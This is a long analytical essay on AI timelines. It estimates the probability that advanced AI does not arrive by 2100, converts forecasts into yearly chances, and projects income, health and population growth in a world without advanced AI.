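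By 2026 part of the forecast had held up well. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Alexander credits Cotra and Davidson with coming close on the price of computing and companies' willingness to spend, and so roughly foreseeing the boom in data centres. But they ignored the length of training runs and badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which they put at 30% a year when it was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows less than 4-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about a single image-recognition task, and later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

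Alexander judges that the premises were impressive but the conclusion put AGI twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so he is comparing the conclusion with what forecasters expect now. The successful predictions were also in the easier half of the problem. Extrapolating budgets and chip prices takes careful bookkeeping, but estimating how much computing AGI needs takes a theory of intelligence, and nobody can check that estimate until someone builds AGI.

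Davidson's later takeoff model adds feedback. As computing power grows and algorithms improve, AI automates more of the economy and of AI research, which speeds up both. One published run samples the inputs from Davidson's beliefs, with a median requirement of about 10^36 operations using 2022 algorithms. It gives a 50% chance of full economic automation by 2043, 80% by 2070 and 89% before 2100, which makes q 11%.

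The same author has produced a q of 80% and a q of 11%, even though the lower one is for the more demanding event. The two are consistent because the prior leaves out nearly all the evidence that the takeoff model uses. The 11% expresses one person's beliefs about dozens of uncertain quantities, so it isn't an independent measurement, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field lacks independent validation of its influential models. Because the model's inputs are technical and economic, the 11% probably understates the chance that wars or bans delay AI. Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress would lower the figure.

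### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach a very different answer by listing the steps required for transformative AGI to exist by 2043. They estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply the probabilities together.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
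| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number. The steps would need to average 79% for the product to reach even 10%.

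The usual objection is that the steps depend on one another. Suppose a project has five steps, and progress is equally likely to be fast, giving each step a 90% chance of success, or slow, giving each a 10% chance. Each step is 50% likely to succeed on its own, and multiplying the five probabilities gives about 3%. But the chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because success in one step is evidence of fast progress, which makes the other steps more likely to succeed too.

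Multiplication still works if the probabilities are properly conditional. In the example, the second step has an 82% chance once the first has succeeded, and the third has an 89% chance once both have. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they made their probabilities conditional in this way. They assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's, but would also face more risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics. The remaining objection is that they may not have adjusted enough, because people find it hard to imagine a world where four difficult steps have already succeeded, and tend to judge the fifth as though they were still in the present one.

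The 16% for running costs lowers the overall probability the most, and it depends heavily on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. Davidson's calculations use 10^15 operations a second. If the lower figure is right and AGI needs about as much computing as a brain, the gap in cost has already mostly closed.

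The 0.4% estimate is for AGI by 2043, so it does not imply a q of 99.6%. Several of the steps are improbable because 2043 is soon. A war that stops chip production for ten years, for example, could rule out AGI by 2043 but have little effect on the chance of AGI by 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call AGI likely in general and expect much higher probabilities after 2043.

Davidson gives an example of how much a longer deadline can raise the probability. If three independent advances are still missing, applying Laplace's rule to each, counting from 1956, gives a 0.8% chance of having all three by 2036 and a 22% chance by 2120. Independence is a severe assumption even in this example. The result would be the same if researchers had already made 997 of 1,000 necessary advances, because those successes would not affect the estimate for the last three.

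Raising the probability of each of the ten steps to 90% for 2100 would give a 35% chance of AGI, while 95% would give 60% and 99% would give 90%. Few people can distinguish between step probabilities of 90%, 95% and 99% by intuition, so the method is a poor way to estimate q.

### Claims that it can't be done

Some critics think that human-level AI is impossible in principle. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued this from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They said that humans can see that such statements are true, so the mind can't be a program. The common reply is that humans can see this only if they know the system to be consistent, and nobody could know that about a system as complicated as a brain. The argument is also about mathematical insight, whereas forecasts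 define AGI by performance. A program could do the work of accountants and biologists whether or not it had that insight.

Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, argued that human skill depends on bodily know-how and a sense of context that nobody can write down as rules. This was a strong objection to the AI of the 1960s, which ran on written rules, but it has much less force against systems that learn from examples.

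A newer claim is that AGI is possible in principle but intractable. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues presented a proof that no efficient procedure can learn human-like behaviour from data, so the computing power needed would grow far faster than the difficulty of the task. Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed. Human behaviour is full of regularities, and learning systems have built-in tendencies that may suit those regularities, so even if the problem is hard in general, the cases people care about may not be.

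The best reply to claims that advanced AI is impossible is Davidson's point that humans already show general intelligence is possible. Evolution produced human intelligence with a finite amount of computation, and each brain runs on little power. This doesn't prove that engineers can match it by 2100, or at the cost some definitions require, but it makes strict impossibility hard to defend.

Suppose someone in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses the calendar-year prior with f at 1/300. After 64 failures, the 20% rises only to 23%, because the prior never gave AGI much chance of arriving by 2020. The chance of AGI by 2100 is then 14%, compared with 18% if the possibility that AGI is impossible is ignored. Including that possibility makes a larger difference for someone who already expects AGI this century, because q can never go below the weight on impossibility,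 however fast AI progresses.

Some weaker arguments would make advanced AI before 2100 unlikely rather than impossible. One is that people have been overpromising about AI since the 1950s. Karnofsky reports that this peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, so there hasn't been a steady run of failed forecasts. Another is that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden transformation look unlikely. Karnofsky answers that growth has mostly accelerated over longer periods, and that one extrapolation of the whole record has growth exploding between 2043 and 2065. He reasonably doesn't rely on that date, since the last two centuries fit the pattern badly. Two centuries of steady growth are a stronger reason to doubt a transformation by 2036 than by 2100.

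### Four ways to reach 2100 without advanced AI

A q of 20% is the combined probability of the different ways advanced AI could fail to arrive before 2100. The main ones are that the technology hits a limit, computing power and money run out, governments permanently stop development, or a catastrophe stops it. These lead to very different worlds, so the share of q assigned to each also matters for projecting welfare without AI.

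**Technical limits.** Current methods could stall before reaching AGI, and researchers could fail to find better ones. In 2021 Davidson wrote that AI was nowhere near running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. Since then progress has been faster than most forecasters expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, but that contaminated training data and deliberate optimisation make these benchmarks less informative. AI could do very well on tests and still lack an ability that real jobs require, such as learning from a few days' experience.

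A limit of this kind would also have to last until 2100. By then AI research will be 144 years old, nearly twice the median completion time in Davidson's list of successful technologies. Someone who thinks that language models are a dead end should expect a delay, but needs a further reason to think that no other approach will work for 74 years. Such a limit still seems to be the largest contributor to q, because nobody knows what AGI requires.

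Spending on computing power for AI has kept up with forecasts so far, but it can't keep growing at that rate. A training run 1,000 times as expensive as a $100 billion one would cost roughly the world's yearly output. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also see no successor to the transistor and expect hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. The rapid growth of the 2020s is therefore temporary, and if it doesn't lead to AGI, later progress will probably be slower.

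If the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until about 2100 and then levels off, Davidson's researcher-year version gives, as judged from 1956, a 67% chance of no AGI after 150 years of effort and a 41% chance after 1.2 million years. These figures are too pessimistic about the technology because they come from a prior that ignores what AI can do, but they show how slowly the chance falls once the number of researchers stops growing. Each further 1% increase in total research effort then takes longer, so waiting another century helps little.

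**A lasting ban or slowdown.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that regulation derails transformative AGI before 2043 at 30%. A delay has a much smaller effect on the chance of arrival by 2100. In the takeoff model's distribution, delaying every arrival date by 10 years would raise q from 11% to about 14%, and delaying them by 30 years would raise it to about 20%.

The 2026 calls to slow AI development mostly concern the pace of the next few years. They are a reason to shift some probability from the 2020s to the 2030s and 2040s, but only a weak reason to raise q. A ban that lasted until 2100 would need to hold in every country able to build AGI, through many changes of government. It would also become harder to enforce if algorithms kept improving. Even a 30% annual gain in efficiency would cut the computing power needed for a given system tenfold in nine years, so inspectors would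 have to watch ever smaller data centres. A ban that also stopped research on algorithms would avoid this problem but would be even harder to enforce.

**Catastrophe.** A world war or an engineered pandemic could destroy the industries that AI depends on. The steps for war, pandemics and depressions in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list together imply a 40% chance that at least one of these events prevents AGI by 2043. Delaying advanced AI past 2100 would take much worse damage, because economies usually recover from wars and depressions within a few decades. Davidson's 0.2% yearly risk of major disruption adds up to about 14% by 2100. Catastrophe should contribute well under 14 percentage points to q, because only disruptions that come before advanced AI count, and AI would cause some of the others.

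These routes are a useful check on an estimate of q made by another method. Someone who puts q at 50% has to divide 50 percentage points among them, which is hard to do without a strong view about technical limits, unless the definition of AI is very demanding.

### Updating the prior

An estimator now has a prior of 80% for q, and estimates of 11% to 25% from models and surveys. There is no good reason to believe an average of the two, because the prior contains no information about today's AI. Averaging 80% and 11%, for example, gives about 46%. Averaging would also keep q at 40% or more even if the evidence showed beyond doubt that AGI was coming next year.

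Bayes' rule is the better way to combine them. Write L for how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2100 than if it doesn't. The prior puts the odds of arrival at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and the evidence multiplies those odds by L, so:

q = 4 / (4 + L)

| L | q |
|---|---|
| 1 (the evidence is worthless) | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 16 | 20% |
| 32 | 11% |

L depends on two judgements. The first is how likely AI as capable as today's would be in 2026 if AGI were going to arrive by 2100. This probability is well below 100%, since AGI in 2090 would be compatible with quite weak systems now. Suppose it is 40%. The second is how likely such systems would be if AGI were not going to arrive by 2100, in which case AI would have come this far and then fallen short for another 74 years. If that probability is 5%, L is 8 and q is 33%. At 2.5%, q would be 20%, and at 10% it would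 be 50%. Most of the disagreement about q is about this second judgement.

In 2021, Karnofsky used the 20% as a starting point in roughly this way and judged that it left no enormous burden of proof. If we ignore the difference in definitions, his two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 implies an L of 8. AI has progressed a great deal since then, so an L between 8 and 20 seems reasonable now, which puts q between 17% and 33%. The lower half of that range overlaps with most of the survey answers about AGI.

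The same evidence should count only once. Surveys, models of computing power and benchmark results all partly reflect the progress of the last few years. An estimator who assigns each an L of 4 and multiplies them gets a combined L of 64, and a q of 6%, from what may be a single body of evidence. The versions of the prior that use computing power already include some of its growth.

L also depends on what AI has to do. Recent progress is weaker evidence about cheap robots than about work on a computer, so L should be smaller and q higher for an action whose value depends on physical work.

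## Turning a probability by 2100 into a yearly chance

A single q for 2100 doesn't show when advanced AI arrives in the futures where it does arrive. The programme from the first section is worth 8 million raises a year until AI ends the benefit. Suppose q is 20% and we count only the years from 2027 to 2100. The programme is then worth 144 million raises if AI arrives at the end of 2030 in the other 80% of futures, and 560 million if it arrives at the end of 2095 in them.

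An estimate therefore needs S(t), the probability that AI has not arrived by the end of year t, for every year it covers. The two-branch formula then applies to each year separately:

value = sum over all years t of [S(t) × B(t) + (1 − S(t)) × A(t)]

Here B(t) is the action's benefit in year t if AI hasn't arrived, and A(t) is its benefit if AI has. A(t) has to be an average over possible arrival dates, since the world one year after AI arrives may be very different from the world fifty years after.

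### A constant yearly chance

The simplest way to get S(t) from q is to assume that the yearly chance, h, never changes. A world that reaches the end of N years without AI has to get through each of them, with a probability of 1 − h each time, so:

no-AI probability = (1 − h)^N

h = 1 − (no-AI probability)^(1/N)

There are 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, so a q of 20% gives a yearly chance, h, of 1 − 0.2^(1/74), or about 2.2%. Davidson's q of 80% covers 2021 to 2100, so N is 80 and h is about 0.3%. The yearly chance is nearly eight times as high in the first case, where q is a quarter as large.

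The yearly chance of arrival applies only to futures in which AI hasn't yet arrived, and there are fewer of these each year. Dividing the 80% chance of arrival by 74 years therefore gives a yearly chance that is too low, 1.1%. At that rate, q would be about 45% instead of 20%.

### The yearly chances in LEAP's answers

The LEAP experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. These forecasts provide four points on the curve, and the conversion formula gives the yearly chance between them.

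| Period | No AGI at start | No AGI at end | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 100% | 80% | 1.7% |
| 2040–2050 | 80% | 60% | 2.6% |
| 2051–2065 | 60% | 40% | 2.7% |
| 2066–2100 | 40% | 20% | 2.0% |

A constant yearly chance of 2.2% gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 instead of the panel's 20%, and a 57% chance by 2065 instead of 60%. These errors happen to cancel over the whole period, so both curves give about 36 expected years without AGI between 2027 and 2100. A programme with the same benefit every year until AGI arrives is therefore worth the same on either curve. A programme whose benefits come mostly in the 2030s is worth slightly more on the panel's curve.

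The numbers in the table are less exact than they look, because they combine medians from separate questions. Suppose one expert gives a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median year of 2040. A second gives 80% and 2070, and a third gives 40% and 2050. The medians are 80% and 2050, which together imply a 40% chance by 2050. But the second and third experts' answers each imply less than 40%, so the median chance by 2050 is also less than 40%.

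The fall in the yearly chance after 2065 also depends heavily on the median of 80%. If the Forecasting Research Institute had found a median of 90% and the same quartiles, the yearly chance would be about 3.3% both before and after 2065. The panel's answers are therefore only weak evidence that the yearly chance peaks in the middle of the century.

### Forecasts with a sharper peak

A constant rate fits some individual forecasts much worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a detailed simulation of AI progress. Eli Lifland, who helped create the simulation, adjusted its output using his own judgement and gave a 10% chance of an "automated coder" by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. An automated coder could replace all the programmers at a company developing AGI, so it would probably arrive before AGI itself. A constant rate that matches his 90% by 2085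 would give only a 22% chance by mid-2032, compared with his 50%.

Ord's essay for Forethought contains enough figures to derive yearly chances from his own forecast and from Kokotajlo's. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next and 37% later.

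| Forecaster | What arrives | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AGI | 1.7% to 2039 | 2.6% to 2065 | 2.0% to 2100 |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | 4% to 2031 | 6–7% to 2038 | 2% to 2126 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts | 11% to January 2029 | 15% to January 2033 | 7% to about 2051 |
| Eli Lifland | Automated coder | 7% to mid-2027 | 11% to mid-2032 | 3% to 2085 |

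All four rise and then fall, but their peaks differ in height and date. Davidson's prior falls too, since an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100 imply about 0.5% a year until 2036 and 0.2% afterwards. Ege Erdil's forecast is an exception. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he gives around a 30% chance that AI will fully automate remote work within ten years. Together with his median of 2045, this implies a nearly constant yearly chance of a little over 3%.

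### Why the yearly chance would fall

Part of the fall in the yearly chance comes from uncertainty about how hard AGI is to build. Suppose it is equally likely to be a fairly easy problem, with a 10% chance of being solved each year, or a hard one, with a 0.5% chance. The chance in the first year is 5.25%. After 30 years without AGI, the problem is almost certainly the hard one, and the yearly chance has fallen to about 0.9%, even though the chance under each possibility has stayed the same. Anyone who gives weight to forecasters who disagree with each other should therefore expect the yearly chance to fall eventually.

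The other part comes from growth in the inputs to AI research. If AGI needs some unknown amount of computing power, the yearly chance depends on how much of the range of possible amounts each year's growth covers. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in computing power has a 10% chance of producing AGI if the previous ones haven't. The yearly chance is then 4.3% if computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, and 1% if it grows 1.25-fold.

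Those two growth rates come from the research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Thomas Kwa wrote it for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In his model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth slows to 2-fold in 2030, then gradually falls to 1.25-fold in 2058. Human labour for AI research doubles every year until 2029, then grows by 10% a year.

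Better algorithms might make up for slower growth in computing power, but finding them also takes computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using METR's "time horizon". This is the length of software task that AI can complete with a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, and algorithm quality depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Both the time horizon and computing power grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of the time horizon.

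They then applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests.

Some data support the proportionality. Within two families of language models, each using the same algorithms at different sizes, the time horizon rose with computing power at roughly the predicted steady rate, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The weakest part is the assumption that researchers' labour doesn't limit progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little (halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, rather than half). But the model assumes that AI systems will not do so much of the research that progress speeds up without more computing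 power. If they do, the yearly chance could keep rising after the growth in computing power slows.

### When fast growth is likely to end

Computing power was still growing very fast in late 2026, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs of this aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

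The leading companies have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years. After that, they can't grow faster than the industry for long. Fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

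Large projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and deployment. This moves the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their maximum useful length, about nine months, around 2027.

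Financial forecasts are less helpful. In November 2026, the bank UBS forecast AI capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026). Annual growth would then fall from 40% in 2027 to 7% in 2028. But analysts' forecasts have been far too low before. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that their forecasts of 2027 spending by five large companies had risen by an average of 183%.

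The evidence suggests that growth will start to slow between 2028 and the early 2030s, but not stop suddenly. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding more and better chips, and researchers would keep finding better methods. If AGI mainly needs more computing power, the yearly chance of its arrival should peak around 2030 and then decline over decades, roughly as in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. LEAP's later and flatter peak makes more sense if AGI also needs ideas that more computing power won't supply quickly, or if its running costs take a long time to fall.

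### Extending the curve past 2100

Surveys give almost no direct guidance on the years after 2100. The main exception is the half of AI Impacts' respondents who answered in years and could name any number. In 2023, their median answer for a 90% chance of machines doing all occupations was 100 years, and about 15% of them answered 500 years or more. The combined curve that Adamczewski takes from the original analysis rises from 50% in 2110 to 80% in 2843, a yearly chance of only about 0.12%. This slow rise mostly reflects the respondents who think full automation is very far off or impossible, and the type of curve the analysts chose.

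An estimator therefore has to choose a rule. The table starts from a q of 20% in 2100 and applies three rules. The falling chance is 1 in 50 in 2101, 1 in 51 in 2102, 1 in 52 in 2103, and so on. This is Davidson's updating formula with a first-trial probability of 1/50 and one virtual success.

| Yearly chance after 2100 | No AI by 2200 | No AI by 2300 | Expected years without AI, 2101–2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
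| Constant at 2% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 10 |
| Falling from 2% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 16 |
| Zero | 20% | 20% | 40 |

By 2300, the probability that AI has not arrived is more than 50 times higher if the yearly chance of arrival is zero after 2100 than if it stays constant. The last column shows the effect on an undiscounted estimate of a benefit that continues until AI arrives. The period from now to 2100 contains 36 expected years of benefit. The two centuries after 2100 contain slightly more than that if the yearly chance is zero, and about a quarter as many if it is constant.

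Stopping the calculation at 2100 leaves out all of these years. The opposite mistake is to treat q as the probability that AI never arrives, which means using the zero row. That row is right only if everything still holding AI back in 2100 is permanent. It should include the probability that AGI is impossible and the probability of a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers, but not the probability of a ban or a temporary shortage of computing power. The falling rule seems the best default, because 145 years of failure by 2101 would be a good reason to think the problem is hard, but not that it is impossible.

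With Davidson's q of 80%, a constant yearly chance of 0.28% leaves a 61% chance of no AI by 2200 and 46% by 2300, while a yearly chance of zero after 2100 leaves 80% at both dates. The ratios between the two rules' results are much smaller than in the table, but the differences in percentage points are larger, so the choice of rule affects more of the estimate's total value.

### Medians and passing years

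Treating the median as the date when AI arrives is a mistake, because the expected wait can be much longer. At a constant 2.2% a year, the median wait is about 32 years, but the expected wait is about 46 years because some possible waits are very long. The difference is proportionally larger for Lifland's forecast. Its median is only six and a half years after he made it, yet it implies about 18 expected years without an automated coder before 2085. An estimator who stops counting benefits at that median would miss almost two thirds of them.

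The curve also needs updating as years pass without AI. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2039, LEAP's figures imply a q of 0.2/0.8, or 25%. That rises to 33% if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2050, and to 50% by the end of 2065. Using the original 20% for the 61 years after 2039 would give a yearly chance of arrival of 2.6%, while the panel's curve implies an average of 2.2%.

This calculation uses only the fact that AGI hasn't arrived, and by then there will be other evidence. Kwa's model gives a median date of 2032 for AI that automates 99% of AI research and development. He thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. He based the model on educated guesses and about 15 hours of work, so missing that date wouldn't be very surprising. But if it is missed, someone who accepts his view now should think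 a stall or a deliberate slowdown more likely, and so lower the yearly chance for the following decades. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, the forecast may also become less certain if AI seems further away after another year of data, because slower growth in computing power and labour spreads the remaining probability over more years.

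## Projecting income and health without advanced AI

The benefit of an action in a year without advanced AI depends on how many people are alive then, how rich they are and how healthy they are. The simplest assumption is that all three follow their past trends, which have been fairly steady. That assumption could be wrong because much of past growth came from changes that can happen only once, and because a world that reaches 2100 without advanced AI is more likely than most to have suffered a setback.

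### Extending past trends

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) reports that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. The US represents the technological frontier here, meaning the countries that already use the best methods and need new ones to keep growing. The rate persisted through two world wars, the Great Depression and the move from farm work to factories and offices. A forecaster who extended it in 1950 would have predicted later growth well.

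Another 74 years of 2% annual growth would make people 4.3 times as rich in 2100 as they are now. On Clancy's logarithmic scale, the value of a healthy year would rise from 2 to about 3.5.

Most people live in countries behind the technological frontier, which can grow faster by copying existing methods. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) simulates 17 regions up to 2100. Its baseline continues recent trends in automation and includes transformative AI only in separate scenarios, so it suits the no-AI branch. In the baseline, output per worker grows 2.1% a year worldwide and 3.7% a year in China. But sub-Saharan Africa's income per person falls relative to the US, from 5.9% of the US level in 2017 to 4.6% in 2100.

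Growth in average world income mostly reflects changes in the incomes of people who are already rich, so estimates that treat welfare as logarithmic in income should project each region separately and weight the regions by population.

World life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2024, according to GlobeChart's *World Population & Demographics*, a website that republishes UN data. It was about 65 in 1995, so it has risen by almost 0.3 years per year. At that pace it would reach about 95 in 2100. The UN expects it to rise more slowly, to about 77 by the mid-2050s. If that slower pace continued, it would reach about 84 in 2100. The slowdown is plausible because much of the past rise came from saving infants and children. Once nearly all of them survive, further gains have to come from treating the diseases of old age.

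Longer lives also increase the number of people alive at any time. UN population projections already include this increase, so an estimator who uses them for N(t) should raise u(t) only for better health during life.

### Where the 2% came from

Jones divides US growth since about 1950 into five parts. Only population growth can continue indefinitely in his framework.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Why it can't last |
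|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | People can't spend ever more of their lives in school |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Better allocation of talent and resources | 0.3 | The gains end when nothing is misallocated |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It can, if the population keeps growing |

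Americans' average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year typically raises earnings by 5% to 7%. Graduation rates have been roughly flat since the 1990s. The share of the population in work rose from about 55% to 62% as women took paid jobs.

The figure for allocation is less certain. It comes from work by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues on how declining discrimination against women and Black Americans let more people do the jobs they were good at. Another study found that allocation within US manufacturing had worsened, though at least two thirds of that change may be measurement error.

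Jones attributes one percentage point of growth to new ideas. To divide that point between research and population, he assumes that 1% more researchers eventually raise income by a third of a per cent, and that the labour force grew by 1% a year. Population growth then accounts for about 0.3 points, and the growing share of people who do research accounts for the other 0.7.

If population growth were the only source of income growth from now on, income would grow by 0.3% a year and be only 25% higher in 2100. That forecast is too pessimistic, because researchers are still such a small part of the workforce that their share could grow by 2% a year until 2100 and end up only 4.3 times as large. On Jones's figures, this would sustain 0.7 percentage points of annual growth. Better allocation and a growing labour force could bring the total to 1.3% a year.

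Ageing slows growth in income per person by reducing the share of people in work. If that share fell back to 55% by 2100, growth would be about 0.16 percentage points a year lower.

A frontier growth rate of 0.7% to 1.3% until 2100 seems a better central assumption than 2%, which suits the optimistic case. Jones notes that growth has already slowed since about 2003, and nobody can name a replacement for the half a percentage point of annual growth that came from education. Defenders of the 2% can fairly reply that new sources of growth have replaced exhausted ones before. Someone who listed the exhausted sources in 1950 might not have foreseen the large-scale entry of women into paid work.

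### Why growth depends on the number of researchers

Population growth can raise income per person because any number of people can use the same idea. A million office workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and more people produce more ideas. In semi-endogenous growth theory, which builds on this reasoning, research causes growth, but policies such as research subsidies can't raise the long-run growth rate.

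The simplest version of Jones's model has three equations:

y = A^σ × (1 − s)

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

R = s × L

Here y is income per person, A is the stock of ideas, L is the population, s is the share of people who do research, and R is the number of researchers. The exponent σ sets how much ideas raise output. A λ below 1 means researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

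For A to grow at a constant rate, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. In terms of growth rates:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

If s is fixed, the number of researchers grows at the same rate as the population, n. The stock of ideas then grows at λn/β. Since income grows σ times as fast as the stock of ideas:

long-run growth rate of income per person = (λσ/β) × n

Economists write the fraction in brackets as γ, and Jones uses a value of about one third. With that value, population growth of 1% a year leads to long-run income growth of about a third of a per cent a year. Because ideas spread between countries, n covers all the countries that produce them, taken together, so France's income doesn't depend mainly on the number of French people.

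In the theory, β must be above zero. If it were zero, adding researchers would speed up growth, but US productivity growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s while research effort has grown many times larger. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in individual technologies. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

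Jones converts these findings into a β of about 0.2 for chips, 3 for the US economy as a whole, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. With a β of 3 and no duplication, each doubling of A multiplies the research needed for the next 1% improvement by eight.

The estimate that β is 3 depends on how one counts researchers. Official statistics mostly cover manufacturing and miss much of the work that goes into starting firms. If this uncounted research has grown more slowly than the research in the statistics, β is lower than 3. But Bloom and colleagues found a positive β in almost every area they studied, including medicine, so the evidence that β is positive is much stronger than the evidence that it is 3.

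### How a shrinking population ends growth

With a constant population, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero, but people keep finding ideas and income keeps rising, ever more slowly. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, shows that income instead approaches a ceiling if the population shrinks. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to about 100 years of work at today's level, which can improve technology only by a limited amount.

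To find the ceiling, suppose the population shrinks at a rate η and the stock of ideas now grows at a rate g. In year t its growth rate is g × e^(−ληt) × (A(0)/A(t))^β, because there are fewer researchers and the ideas are harder to find. Adding up this growth over time gives:

A(t)/A(0) = [1 + (βg/λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

As t grows, the expression in square brackets approaches 1 + βg/(λη). If g and η are both 1%, β is 3 and λ is 1, this limit is 4, and its cube root is about 1.6. With σ set to 1, income per person therefore never rises more than about 60% above today's level. If β is 2 and λ is 3/4, which fits the same evidence, the maximum rise is 90%. Even if ideas never got harder to find, income would stop rising at 2.7 times today's level.

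The next table shows income per person relative to today under three population paths. It uses the same equations, starting from the end of 2026 with β at 3 and λ at 1, and leaves out any further gains from education, allocation or a growing research share.

| Population | 2100 | 2300 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 1.6 | 3.5 | None |
| Stays constant | 1.5 | 2.1 | None |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

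If ideas kept raising income by 1% a year, income per person would be 2.1 times today's level in 2100 and 15 times in 2300. Projected income falls short of this by 2100 mostly because ideas get harder to find. The population path makes little difference to income per person by 2100 but a large difference by 2300, so Jones's ceiling matters mainly for estimates that count benefits for several centuries.

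### Will the population shrink?

The UN's 2024 projections have the world population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084, and IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports a projected fall to 10.2 billion in 2100. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance of a peak this century, compared with about 30% a decade earlier. The population keeps growing until the peak mainly because the large generations born when birth rates were higher are now having children of their own, which Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* calls demographic momentum.

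These projections may be too high. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) puts world fertility at 2.2 births per woman in 2025 and finds China's population already 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection. Under the UN's low-fertility scenario, world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. Wood Mackenzie expected new UN projections in July 2026, but the UN Population Division was still showing its 2024 projections in November.

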